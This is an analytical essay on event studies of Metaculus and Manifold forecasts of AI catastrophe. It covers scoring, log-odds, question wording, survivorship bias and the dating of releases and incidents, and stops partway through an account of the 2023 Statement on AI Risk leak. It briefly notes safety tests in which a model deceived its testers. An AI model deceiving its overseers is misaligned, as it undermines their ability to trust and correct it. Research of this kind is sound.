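# Did forecasts of AI catastrophe move on incidents or on model releases? Event studies of Metaculus and Manifold, 2023–2025

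## Forecasting platforms, catastrophe questions and event studies

Metaculus and Manifold are websites where members of the public forecast future events. Each site charts a running probability for every question, including some about disasters that artificial intelligence might cause, from an accident with a hundred deaths to human extinction. Researchers can use these charts to check when the forecast probability of disaster moved, whether after a developer released a stronger model, after an AI system did some harm, or at no particular time. Economists' standard method for such checks is the event study, which they have used on share prices, regulation and elections.

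### How the two platforms work

On Metaculus, users or staff propose a question, moderators help clarify its terms, and forecasters give a probability between 0.1% and 99.9% rather than placing a bet. They can change their forecasts until the question closes. The site publishes a community prediction, which is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Once the outcome is clear, an administrator resolves the question and the forecasters receive their scores. Forecasters can win money only in some tournaments, which divide a prize pool according to performance.

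The scores are meant to reward forecasters for entering the probabilities they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* first describes a naive rule that sets the score equal to the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, someone who believes 80% does best by entering as close to 100% as the site allows, since every extra point on the likelier outcome raises the expected score. Under a "proper" scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by entering what they believe. The Brier score is the easiest proper rule to check by hand. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes 30% and enters 30% expects a score of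 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and entering 10% or 50% instead raises that to 0.25. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, which are also proper.

Scores also build up over the life of a question. In a worked example from Metaculus, a five-day question resolves Yes, and a forecast of 80% earns 14 points for each day it stands, while a forecast of 20% loses 17. So a forecaster who doesn't update after important news gets a lower score, at least in principle. But the scores for a question that resolves in 2032 are years away, and if extinction occurred, nobody would be alive to see the scores for a question about it. Metaculus replaced an older points system with its present scores in November 2023, so the incentives also changed partway through the 2023–2025 period.

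Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money called mana. According to Manifold, users buy YES or NO shares in an outcome, each share pays 1 mana if it turns out right and nothing if it turns out wrong, and buying pushes the price up. Traders who will pay up to 75 mana for a possible return of 100 are acting as if the chance were 75%, so the site displays the price as a probability. Mana can't be exchanged for cash, though Manifold ran a sweepstakes programme until February 2025, according to Ahmed in *Manifold Predictions Review*. Traders do gain standing. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* describes play money as a reputation system in disguise, since the amount a trader holds roughly measures how well they forecast.

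Two features of Manifold affect how to interpret its charts. First, traders can sell before a question resolves, so someone who buys YES at 10% and sells at 15% a week later profits whether or not the disaster happens. This gives traders a reason to react quickly to news even on very distant questions, which Metaculus forecasters mostly lack, but it also rewards guessing what other traders will think. Second, a market's creator normally decides how it resolves and may use their own judgment. Whether AI "caused" a disaster is a matter of judgment, so the price partly reflects how traders expect the creator to decide.

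Polymarket and Kalshi work much like Manifold, but with dollars. On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, for instance, a share priced at 68 cents implies a 68% chance and pays a dollar if it is right. Neither site seems to have a market on AI disaster. Polymarket's AI markets in a listing by Struct, a data service, covered which company would have the best model at the end of the month and whether the US would enact an AI safety bill. Its closest market to the subject may be one on whether the developer Anthropic would pause AI training, which stood at 40% in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The Information reported that both sites have taken bets on whether OpenAI will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as smart as a person.

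Pietruska points out in *Catastrophe markets* that both sites take bets on hurricanes and earthquakes, so a general reluctance to take bets on disasters can't be the whole explanation. But Polymarket did take down a market on nuclear detonation, which had drawn close to a million dollars in a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*. For AI catastrophe, then, the usable evidence comes from people who were playing for points or mana.

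### Harm and ability are separate questions

A catastrophe question is about whether AI will cause deaths or damage above a stated threshold. In Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, the threshold is 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In January 2025, the community prediction, a median, was 75%, from 135 forecasters. The mean of their forecasts was 64.1%, so a fair number must have been far below the median.

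That is a low bar for a catastrophe, so the probability is high. The deadline matters about as much as the threshold. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has nearly the same bar (each death counts as $10 million, so a hundred deaths reach the threshold) and a separate probability for each year. In July 2025, its probabilities ranged from 15% for a disaster by the end of 2025 to 71% for one by the end of 2030. Probabilities on extinction questions are far lower.

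A capability question is about what AI will be able to do, and when. The best known is probably the Metaculus question "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?", on which forecasters give a spread of dates and the site publishes a median. The question is not about harm. Someone could expect such a system next year and think it perfectly safe, or expect it in 2060 and think that simpler systems will have crashed a power grid long before. Real-money contracts can be narrower still. The one displayed in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays out if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, so traders are betting on the company's announcement as much as on the technology.

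### What an event study does

An event study compares a price shortly before some event with the price shortly after. The span between the two readings is the window. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, write the full effect of an event as

E = (price after − price before) / (1 − π),

where π is the probability that people already gave the event when the window opened. The division is there because prices move early. If investors thought a merger 80% likely, the share price had already absorbed four fifths of its effect, and the announcement itself reveals only the remaining fifth.

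Their example is the 2004 election night, when George W. Bush was seeking re-election against John Kerry. At about 3 p.m., exit polls that seemed to favour Kerry leaked. Over the next two hours, Bush's chance of winning on a prediction market fell by about 30 percentage points, and the S&P 500 index of US shares fell by about 0.7%. Scaled up to a 100-point swing to Kerry, the fall in the index is 2.3% (0.7 / 0.30). As the votes were counted between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., Bush's chance rose by 65 points and the index by 1.3%, which scales to 2.0%. Using the same method on every half hour of the night, Snowberg and colleagues estimated that a Bush victory was worth 2.1% of the stock market, with a standard error of 0.5. *Partisan Impacts on the Economy*, by the same economists, found a similar effect of 2 to 3% for Republican victories since 1880.

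The case shows how badly an event study can go without a prediction market. Snowberg and colleagues imagined a researcher who has only share prices and must pick a sensible start and end for the window. Nine reasonable windows gave estimates from −1.5% to 2.6%. When the researcher also had to guess Bush's prior chances (30%, 50% or 90%), the range widened to between −7.5% and 12.8%, and only one of the 27 estimates was correct. Unrelated news can also distort the results. For the 2006 congressional elections, a window long enough to include the resignation of Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, would have reversed the sign of the estimated effect of the Democrats winning the House.

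In a study of AI catastrophe, the forecast replaces the S&P 500 as the outcome the researcher wants to explain. There is often no second market to measure how much people expected the event, so the study has the weaknesses of a plain event study. A model release that everyone had expected for months may barely move the forecast on the day, however much the release mattered.

Event studies of forecasts assume that a good forecast moves only on news. A forecaster who says 20% today but is sure of saying 30% next week already has the reason for 30% and should say 30% now. Forecasters can still expect their forecasts to move, as long as the possible new values average out to the current one. For example, a forecaster at 20% might be waiting for a test result that has a one in three chance of raising the forecast to 40% and a two in three chance of lowering it to 10%, which averages to 20%. The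 steady fall of a probability as a deadline approaches is also consistent with this rule, because each uneventful day is a small piece of news. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over five years, it should fall to about 8% after one uneventful year. An event study has to allow for this deadline decay before attributing a shift to any event.

Actual forecasters fall short of this. Some movement is mechanical. In the worked example from Metaculus, the community prediction drops from 60% to 50% because one of three forecasters withdraws, although the other two haven't changed their minds. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that forecasts were less accurate on questions where the community prediction had moved more in total. Forecasters may have been reacting to noise, but hard questions would produce the same pattern because they attract both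 more news and more error. Forecasters also react late. Share prices can drift for weeks after a surprising earnings report, even with real money at stake, and it would be odd if hobbyists were quicker.

### Measuring shifts in odds

Percentage points are a poor scale for comparing shifts across questions, because moves of very different sizes can reflect almost the same amount of evidence. Odds are a better scale. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A move from 1% to 2% takes the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, and a move from 25% to 40% takes them from 1:3 to 2:3, so both moves roughly double the odds.

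Doublings matter because of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on evidence. It can be written as new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio, where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the event were coming than if it weren't. Evidence with a ratio of 2 doubles a person's odds, whether they started at a probability of 1% or 25%. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition. On this log-odds scale, the move from 1% to 2% is a step of 0.70 and the move from 25% to 40% is a step of 0.69.

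Even in log-odds, the same incident can warrant different changes in forecasts on different questions. A chatbot error that costs a company $300 million is strong evidence about billion-dollar accidents but very weak evidence about extinction, so the accident forecast should move more.

### Two hypotheses about what forecasters learn from

Forecasters may update their estimates of catastrophe in response to harm that occurs. They would then be treating a catastrophe as the extreme end of a range of accidents and judging its likelihood roughly as an insurer judges the risk of a great flood, from the number and size of smaller ones. Alternatively, they may update on evidence of what AI can do, on the view that a catastrophe becomes possible only once systems pass some level of ability. Past accidents would then be a poor guide, because they involved systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.

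If forecasters learn from harm, the probability of catastrophe should jump after incidents (publicly reported cases in which an AI system caused harm or was shown to behave dangerously). The jumps should be larger for worse and more surprising incidents, and model releases should have little effect. If forecasters learn from what models can do, the probability should jump after releases that beat expectations and fall after disappointing ones, and forecasts on capability questions should move on the same days. A year of fast technical progress and no serious accidents should lower the forecasts of people who count accidents and raise the forecasts of people who watch for a capability threshold.

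Forecasters could do both, and the threshold of the question probably affects the mix. On the billion-dollar questions, a serious incident comes close to being a partial Yes, so a jump there is almost automatic. A jump on an extinction question would be more informative. The events also overlap. When a developer finds in its own tests that a model deceived its testers, the finding counts as an incident, although nobody was hurt, and is also evidence of ability. Developers often publish such results on the day they release the model, so timing alone can't separate the two explanations.

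The same event could also move a forecast in either direction. After a frightening accident, a forecaster who expects governments to act could reasonably lower their probability of something worse. A new model that is both stronger and better behaved than expected could give the same forecaster reasons to raise the estimate and reasons to lower it.

This is part of why a flat line is hard to interpret. Forecasters may have seen the event and thought it irrelevant, or they may have expected it and already adjusted their forecasts. Increases from worried users may have offset decreases from reassured ones, or people may have changed their minds without returning to the site to update their forecasts. The published figure can also hide changes in the forecasts users did enter. A median doesn't move when people already well above it raise their forecasts. A site that displays whole percentages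 will show 1% before and after a rise from 1% to 1.4%, which is a step of 0.34 in log-odds. In the five-year example, a line that stays at 10% through an uneventful year, when deadline decay should have lowered it to 8%, hides a rise of about 0.23 in log-odds.

Comparing the extinction question with a capability question over the same days helps somewhat. If the expected arrival date of general AI moved sharply earlier on the day of a release while the extinction forecast did not change, at least some forecasters were paying attention and thought the model was news. That makes it more plausible that they saw no bearing on extinction, though the people who update one question may not be the ones who forecast on the other.

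## Choosing the questions and rebuilding their histories

Metaculus and Manifold together have dozens of questions about AI disasters. Users wrote them one at a time, with different thresholds, deadlines and criteria for blaming AI, and nobody seems to have published a cleaned set of their histories. A researcher therefore has to choose questions and reconstruct how each forecast moved. The choice matters because a question's wording largely determines which news can move its forecast.

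### The questions by severity

Two Metaculus questions on AI malfunction before 2032 cover the mildest disasters. One requires 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage and stood at 80% in early 2025. The other requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion and stood at 25%, which leaves 55% for a disaster that meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. On Manifold, a user called Scrooge McDuck created eight markets with death tolls from 100 to a billion, including *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* Their prices fall as the death toll rises, from 78% to 7%. In a version with an earlier deadline, traders in early 2025 gave 56% to at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 but only 55% to at least 1,000, which is inconsistent because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000.

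The Ragnarök series on Metaculus covers more severe outcomes in three linked questions. The first, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), is about a fall of that size from any cause within five years. The second is whether AI would cause such a fall (Metaculus, *Ragnarök Question Series*, 2018). The third is whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the human population by 95% (Metaculus, *Ragnarök Question Series*, 2019). *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the creator of the series, sets a 25-year limit for that larger fall.

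Three more Metaculus questions are about extinction or something close to it. The oldest, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), covers every cause. The two newer ones are *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) and *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024).

| Threshold | Source | Opened | Deadline | What counts as caused by AI | Participants and forecast |
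|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or $1bn | Metaculus | probably 2021–22 | end of 2031 | AI behaves unexpectedly; misuse and human negligence excluded | 136; 80% (early 2025) |
| 100 deaths or $1bn | Manifold | by spring 2024 | end of each year, 2025–2030 | decisions of an advanced AI; negligence and some misuse included | 71; 8% to 71% (October 2025) |
| 1,000 deaths or $200bn | Metaculus | probably 2021–22 | end of 2031 | as in the first row | 37; 25% (early 2025) |
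| 100 to 1bn deaths | Manifold | by spring 2024 | end of 2039 | malicious, reckless or poor judgement by the AI; obeying authorised orders excluded | 9 on the 10-million market; 78% to 7% |
| 10% of humanity | Tamay | October 2018 | 2100 | any cause | 398; 35% (August 2025) |
| AI as the cause of that fall | Metaculus | October 2018 | 2100 | mainly the result of deploying AI | 415; 25% (2025) |
| 95% of humanity, given an AI catastrophe | Metaculus | January 2019 | 2100 | as in the row above | 309; 30% (September 2025) |
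| Fewer than 5,000 people left | lbiii | August 2024 | 2100 | very unlikely without AI's involvement in the year before | 76; 2% (October 2025) |
| Extinction within five years of AGI | will_aldred | July 2024 | closes 2036 | any cause | 142; 2% (October 2025) |
| Extinction | jzima | November 2017 | 2100 | any cause | about 1,700; 1% (November 2025) |

The opening dates for the two malfunction questions are guesses based on their use of 2021 dollars, and those for the Manifold questions come from the age of the oldest comments.

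Manifold also has several markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity. Two of them have almost the same question and a 2030 deadline. In early 2025, the one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for thinking extinction likely, stood at 13%, and the one by Martin Randall stood at 5%. Yudkowsky's market refunds everyone in 2027, so its traders are betting on how the price will move before then. The markets with deadlines of 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all between 12% and 13%. Either traders expected nearly all the danger to come before 2060, or they weren't paying much attention to the date. The 2100 market has the most traders, with 814 and a price of 14% in June 2026, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of one user's markets.

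A fixed deadline mixes two beliefs, one about when very capable AI will arrive and one about how dangerous it will be. Suppose a model release convinces forecasters that general AI will come in 2028 instead of 2035. The probability of extinction before 2030 should go up, even if nobody thinks AI any more dangerous than before, while a question with a deadline of 2100 should barely move. On will_aldred's question the clock starts when general AI arrives, so an earlier arrival matters only if forecasters think that an early arrival is worse. Apparently they do. In early 2025, another Metaculus question put the existential risk at 50% if general AI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 29% for 2030–2040, 12% for 2040–2060 and 8% for 2060–2100. (These numbers are very hard to square with the 2% on will_aldred's question.)

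### How the wording decides which news counts

The questions differ on whether a disaster counts when human negligence contributed to it. If an AI system designed a bridge, engineers failed to check the design, and the bridge fell and killed 150 people, the Metaculus malfunction question probably wouldn't count it, because the criteria exclude disasters that result from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the AI. Manifold's billion-dollar market would count it. When a trader asked about people who skip checks that their contract requires, the creator called that "a clear YES". Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, which copies a question by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, would also count the bridge, but if an engineer had reviewed and approved the design, the blame would pass to the engineer. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue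 Artificial Intelligence cause*, which has a threshold of a million deaths, excludes incidents in which the operators knew of the risk and ignored it.

This matters because many real accidents involve human carelessness. If the malfunction question didn't react to such an accident, its small print would be enough to explain why.

The questions differ just as much in how they treat misuse. Scrooge McDuck excludes any AI that was correctly following an authorised person's orders. The creator of the billion-dollar market excludes a chatbot that gives terrorists instructions for an ordinary bomb, but counts one that invents a new and much more powerful bomb. An AI that someone tells to cause a disaster and leaves to plan it also counts, but one that serves as a research assistant doesn't. Another Manifold market, on a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030, includes misuse and war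 and stood at 32% in early 2025. Scrooge McDuck's market on a million deaths stood at 25%, even though it allows ten more years. The 2030 market's broader definition of blame and its option of counting financial damage probably explain most of the gap.

Engineered pandemics are hard to classify. One trader asked Scrooge McDuck whether it would count if a laboratory used AI to design a pathogen that then caused a pandemic. He hadn't decided, but it would depend on how obviously the staff had blundered, the laboratory's safety record and how far the AI's work explained the pathogen's virulence. Yudkowsky raised the same problem under Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, and thought a pandemic built with AI was the most likely way for that market to resolve Yes. Such rulings would matter a good deal if a new model were good at designing viruses.

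A model release can count as an incident if a question's wording includes the financial losses that follow it. When a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek became a sensation in January 2025, technology shares lost about a trillion dollars. The billion-dollar market excludes stock market swings, so its traders could ignore this loss. The market on a million deaths or $100 billion had no explicit exclusion, and neither did the one on a million deaths or $1 trillion before 2070, which stood at 44%. Their creators almost certainly meant direct damage, but a jump in either price that week could have come from traders who hoped for a literal reading, even if nobody's fear of AI had changed.

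Incidents with no known connection to AI can matter too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. A trader suggested that the crash might count as the disaster in the billion-dollar market if ChatGPT had written the bug. The market's creator was reluctant to blame an AI for code that a human had reviewed and submitted.

The counting rules also differ. The billion-dollar market requires a single event. But in a Manifold market on whether people will blame an AI system for 1,000 deaths by 2036, the creator ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars add up over the years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. The ordinary growth of robotaxi services therefore brings that market closer to resolving Yes. The creator made this ruling in December 2025, after trading had begun, and the creator of the billion-dollar market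 clarified its rules on misuse in February 2025. A clarification can move a price on a day with no AI news, so the data should include its date alongside those of releases and incidents.

### The Ragnarök arithmetic

None of the Ragnarök questions gives the probability of an AI catastrophe directly. It comes from multiplying two of them. In early 2025, the community predictions were 33% for a population fall of at least 10% and 40% for AI as the cause of such a fall:

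P(AI catastrophe by 2100) = 0.33 × 0.40 = 0.132

That is 13.2%. The third question stood at 50%, so the chance of AI removing 95% of humanity comes to 6.6%.

Other Metaculus questions have much lower figures: 2% for AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people, and at one point 0.3% for extinction from any cause by 2100. Part of the gap is reasonable, because a fall of 95% would leave about 400 million people, and forecasters on another Metaculus question give only a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of a fall to that level. Multiplying 6.6% by 22% gives 1.5%, which is close to the 2%. The 0.3% is inconsistent with these figures, because extinction from any cause can't be less likely than extinction from AI alone. By November 2025, jzima's question was at 1%, which is closer to the 1.5%.

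A trader posting under Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct* market, which had a 2030 deadline, had the same problem. He multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, from the arrival of weak general AI to extinction after a population collapse, and got a 3.6% chance of extinction by AI within the decade. At the time, Metaculus' forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1.4%.

I think the main reason is simply that different people answer the different questions.

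About 1,700 people have forecast on jzima's question and only 76 on lbiii's. Forecasters also disagree widely within each question. The middle half ranged from 14% to 52% on the population fall and from 15% to 75% on AI as its cause. Multiplying the two low ends gives 2% and the two high ends 39%, so 13.2%, the product of the two medians, may not be any forecaster's actual opinion.

The bigger problem for an event study is that the product can move on news unrelated to AI. Of the 33% chance of a population fall, AI accounts for 13.2 points and everything else for 19.8. If a nuclear crisis adds 6 points to everything else, the total rises to 39%, and AI's share should drop from 40% to about 34% (13.2 / 39), which would keep the product at 13.2%. But if forecasters on the second question don't update, the product becomes 0.39 × 0.40 = 15.6%. The nuclear crisis alone would then look like a rise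 of about 0.2 in the log-odds of an AI catastrophe.

Forecasts for the other causes do change. Between June 2022 and September 2023, according to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, the forecast for a nuclear catastrophe rose from 1.87% to 2.86% and the biotechnology forecast fell from 2.21% to 1.52%. A researcher can partly guard against this by looking separately at the chance of a population fall and the share of it attributed to AI. Greater worry about AI should raise both, whereas a nuclear scare should raise the first and lower the second.

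### When questions open and close

Few questions last from 2023 through 2025. Users open new ones, reword others and replace those that have expired, so an average across questions can move even when no forecaster has changed a prediction.

The questions with short deadlines disappear first. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether an AI cyberattack would be widely blamed for such a disaster before 2025. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023) had the same deadline and concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The two questions drew 84 and 132 forecasters, respectively. Both resolved No around the start of 2025, with final forecasts of 0.5% and 0.4%.

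Anyone who drew up a list from the questions open today would miss both of them, and that would bias the study. A serious cyberattack in 2024 would have moved these two questions more than almost any others, and their forecasters could expect a score within months, whereas the questions still open mostly have deadlines decades away. A sample of survivors is therefore likely to understate how strongly people react to incidents. It also leaves out forecasts that sank towards zero as their deadlines approached, which tilts the average upwards. (A question that resolved Yes would be missing too, along with what may have been the largest jump of all.)

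Replacement questions rarely match the ones they replace. In October 2025, Metaculus had a question on whether a cyberattack on AI systems would cause a major blackout in the United States before 2028, at 11%. Joining it to the infrastructure question's final 0.5% would produce a jump of 3.2 in log-odds, although the two questions are about different disasters and have different deadlines. New questions also don't arrive at random, and people may well write more of them after a frightening incident or an impressive release. Some recent ones have short deadlines again, such as Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, on $100 million of damage in 2026, which had 26 traders and a price of 25%. Others take a while to open. Metaculus' *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously* was still waiting for moderators' approval in December 2024, so nobody could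 forecast on it.

The simplest remedy is to follow one question from beginning to end. The question's meaning then stays fixed, apart from any clarifications, but the result depends on the quirks of that question and its forecasters.

Another option is to chain the changes. For each day or week, the researcher takes every question that was open at both ends, averages the changes in log-odds and adds the average to a running index. Suppose question A falls from 4% in January to 3% in June and then closes, while question B opens at 20% in June and reaches 25% in December. A plain average of the open questions goes from 4% to 11.5% to 25%, which looks like a sharp rise in concern. The chained index falls by 0.30 on question A and rises by 0.29 on question B, so it ends the year almost where it began. But any error stays in the index permanently, and a change of 0.3 counts the same on an accident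 question as on an extinction question. New questions also often swing before they settle, so it is wise to leave out their first few weeks.

The third option is a fixed basket of questions that were open throughout. For 2023–2025, it could include the three Ragnarök questions, jzima's question on extinction and probably the malfunction pair. It would exclude the two extinction questions from 2024 and every short-deadline question that resolved, so the survivorship problem fully applies. A chained index is probably the best main series for a three-year study, with one long-running question as a check.

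### Getting the histories

Metaculus and Manifold both have an API, which lets programs request data. Manifold's API supplies each trade with its time and the price before and after it, so a researcher can rebuild a market's history almost to the second. Metaculus offers forecast data through downloads as well as its API, though access may require an account or permission. These records should be the first choice for any event study.

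The fallback is old copies of the web pages saved by archives and search engines. They are useful for checking figures but poor for dating price changes. Copies of Manifold's billion-dollar market from April and July 2025 show identical prices for all six deadlines. By the October copy, the price for a disaster by the end of 2026 had dropped from 34% to 25%, and the price for one by the end of 2029 had risen from 55% to 62%. A researcher with only these copies could credit the changes to any release or incident between July and October.

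The date on a copy may also be wrong for the figures in it, because an archive can store an old version of a page under a new date. One copy of the Ragnarök question on a 95% fall (Tamay, *Ragnarök Question Series*) is dated October 2025 and shows a forecast of 68%. But the news stories beside the forecast are from October 2024, and the copy shows only 226 forecasters, while a copy from September 2025 already had 309 and a forecast of 30%. Taken at face value, the two copies would show the forecast more than doubling in a month.

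The number of forecasters can roughly date a reading, since it normally only goes up. The question on AI as the cause of a catastrophe had 368 forecasters in autumn 2024 and 433 in October 2025, a gain of about five a month. A Metaculus reading of 30% from 384 forecasters appears under two dates, October 2024 and March 2025. At five new forecasters a month, the real date was probably around the end of 2024. Comments on Manifold also help, because the site displays their age. When the counts differ only slightly, though, there may be no way to tell the readings' dates apart. Two copies of the 100-death malfunction question have the same date, but one has 75% from 135 forecasters and the other 80% from 136, a difference of 0.29 in log-odds.

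Changes to the sites can introduce a break in a series even when the dates are right. Metaculus launched a rewritten, open-source version of its site in 2024. A program written for the old site may not work on the new one, so a researcher who has data from both should compare them over the same days before joining them. The launch announcement also helps with dating, because it appears in Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* above an early reading of lbiii's question. At that reading, 44 forecasters had a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%.

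The loss of the "Metaculus prediction" is more serious. This was a second forecast that gave more weight to people with good track records, and on open questions most users could see only the ordinary community prediction. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* uses the skill-weighted forecast for its 2022 and 2023 figures. Metaculus later withdrew it, so a researcher who continues the series has to switch to the community prediction. At one point, the Ragnarök questions implied a 3.66% chance of a 95% fall in world population caused by AI on the skill-weighted figures and 12.16% on the community ones. Switching from the first to the second would add 1.3 to the log-odds even if no forecaster had changed their mind.

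Manifold's sweepstakes programme, which began in September 2024, can create a break in a question's price history. Every question kept its mana market, but selected questions also had a second market for cash prizes. The two prices came from different bets, so a history should use the mana price throughout. Some traders may still have shifted their attention to the cash markets while the programme ran, which would have made mana prices slower to react to news.

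## Choosing and dating the releases and incidents

A researcher has to finish the list of releases and incidents before looking at the forecasts. AI news is so frequent that anyone who sees a jump in a forecast and then looks for its cause will find a plausible one. Trying several lists is just as risky. If each of 20 independent lists has a 5% chance of producing a false result, the chance of at least one false result is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

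Researchers usually guard against biased date selection with a written rule precise enough that two people applying it separately would choose the same dates. Ideally, neither would have seen the charts, but that is hard to arrange for 2023–2025 because the people most likely to run such a study have been watching these forecasts for years. A list of events that someone compiled for a different purpose is therefore very useful.

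### A rule for releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2026) compiled one such list for *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a study of how US government bond yields moved around model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. They included major updates to the flagship models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and took the dates from the developers' websites where they could. The list has 31 releases on 30 dates because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day.

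The four developers are those that most consistently ranked near the top of the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking based on users comparing two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Each had a model in the top ten in more than 60% of the saved rankings that included any of its models. Meta, the next most consistent, did so in 36%.

This rule involves some hindsight, because the saved rankings run to August 2025 and a developer's later success determines whether its 2023 releases count. A stricter rule would use each developer's rank on the day before the release, but the saved rankings start in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 was released.

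The rule also leaves out DeepSeek's R1, the model that triggered the fall in technology shares in January 2025, and everything by Meta. Even among the four developers, "major" is a matter of judgement. The list includes OpenAI's GPT-4.1 but not its reasoning model o3, released two days later, and Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Opus 4.5.

Such choices can change a study's main result. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) repeated an earlier version of the bond study with a list of 47 models, 23 of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. The pooled effect was close to zero. Pooling could easily hide opposite effects in a study of catastrophe forecasts too, since some people consider open models more dangerous. The safest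 course is to name one main list in advance and also report results for a broader one, such as Andrews and Farboodi's extended list of 44 dates, which adds Meta and DeepSeek.

Even the date of a single release can be uncertain. The first version of the bond study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), dated Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024 and Gemini 2.0 to 11 December 2024. The later version dates them to 15 May 2024 and 30 January 2025, about seven weeks later in each case. The dates probably differ because developers often announce a model, or open it to a few users, well before everyone can use it. Forecasters can react as soon as they learn what a model can do, so the earlier dates are probably better for studying forecasts.

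### A rule for incidents

The natural source for incidents is the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

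That definition covers everything from voice-cloning scams to accidents with self-driving cars, so a study also needs a minimum level of news coverage. This is fairly easy to apply because the database's editors attach all the articles about an event to one record. A researcher could require, say, articles from ten outlets within a week of the first report. The time limit matters because articles about later lawsuits go into the same record, and an incident that became famous a year afterwards wasn't big news at the time. The number ten is arbitrary, and one sensible way to set the threshold is to choose one that yields about as many incidents as releases, so that both hypotheses get a similar number of tests.

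This rule mainly excludes the results of safety tests. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that a risk counts as an incident only once it has become real, and that a backlog of "issues" built up because they didn't meet this condition. A laboratory finding that a model deceives its testers would normally be an issue. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is a near miss if a worker has to cut the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

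Test results may be the news that people worried about extinction care about most, so a study should put these results in a second list, with the same threshold for coverage.

The OECD's incident monitor is a possible alternative. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor identifies events from clusters of news articles, and it covers hazards as well as actual harms. But the OECD used a different method before November 2024, so the data have a break near the end of the study's second year. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also found that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, while others fade or come and go. A fixed threshold will therefore select different kinds of incident in 2023 and 2025.

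The Incident Database's editors prefer to date an incident by when it happened, but forecasters can react only once the news is public, so an event study needs the date of disclosure. For example, in mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which hackers were using its Claude model to do most of the work, and it disclosed the campaign on 13 November. A three-week window around the September date would close before outsiders had heard about it.

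### Leaks and the start of the window

Leakage occurs when people who know about an event before it becomes public can forecast or trade on what they know. Model releases leak partly because developers give outsiders early access for testing. METR, which tests how well models work on their own, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen researched largely by an AI model, reports that OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 about seven months before launch and that testers had versions of GPT-4o about ten weeks before launch. Release dates also leak. According to Björkegren, a Polymarket market on when GPT-5 would come out began to rise four days early.

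The leak of the Statement on AI Risk can be followed almost trade by trade on Manifold. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. Ten days earlier, the Manifold user Quinesweeper had opened three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

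The May market opened at 50%, and traders with no inside knowledge quickly pushed it down to 10%. The user Firstuserhere, who worked in AI and suspected that a statement was coming, kept buying YES. The market had so little money in it that bets of about 300 mana, roughly $3, caused visible spikes. Quinesweeper began buying YES the next day. Since this was his first market, some traders feared that he meant to resolve it falsely and collect the winnings. Manifold's staff had to promise to correct a wrong resolution.

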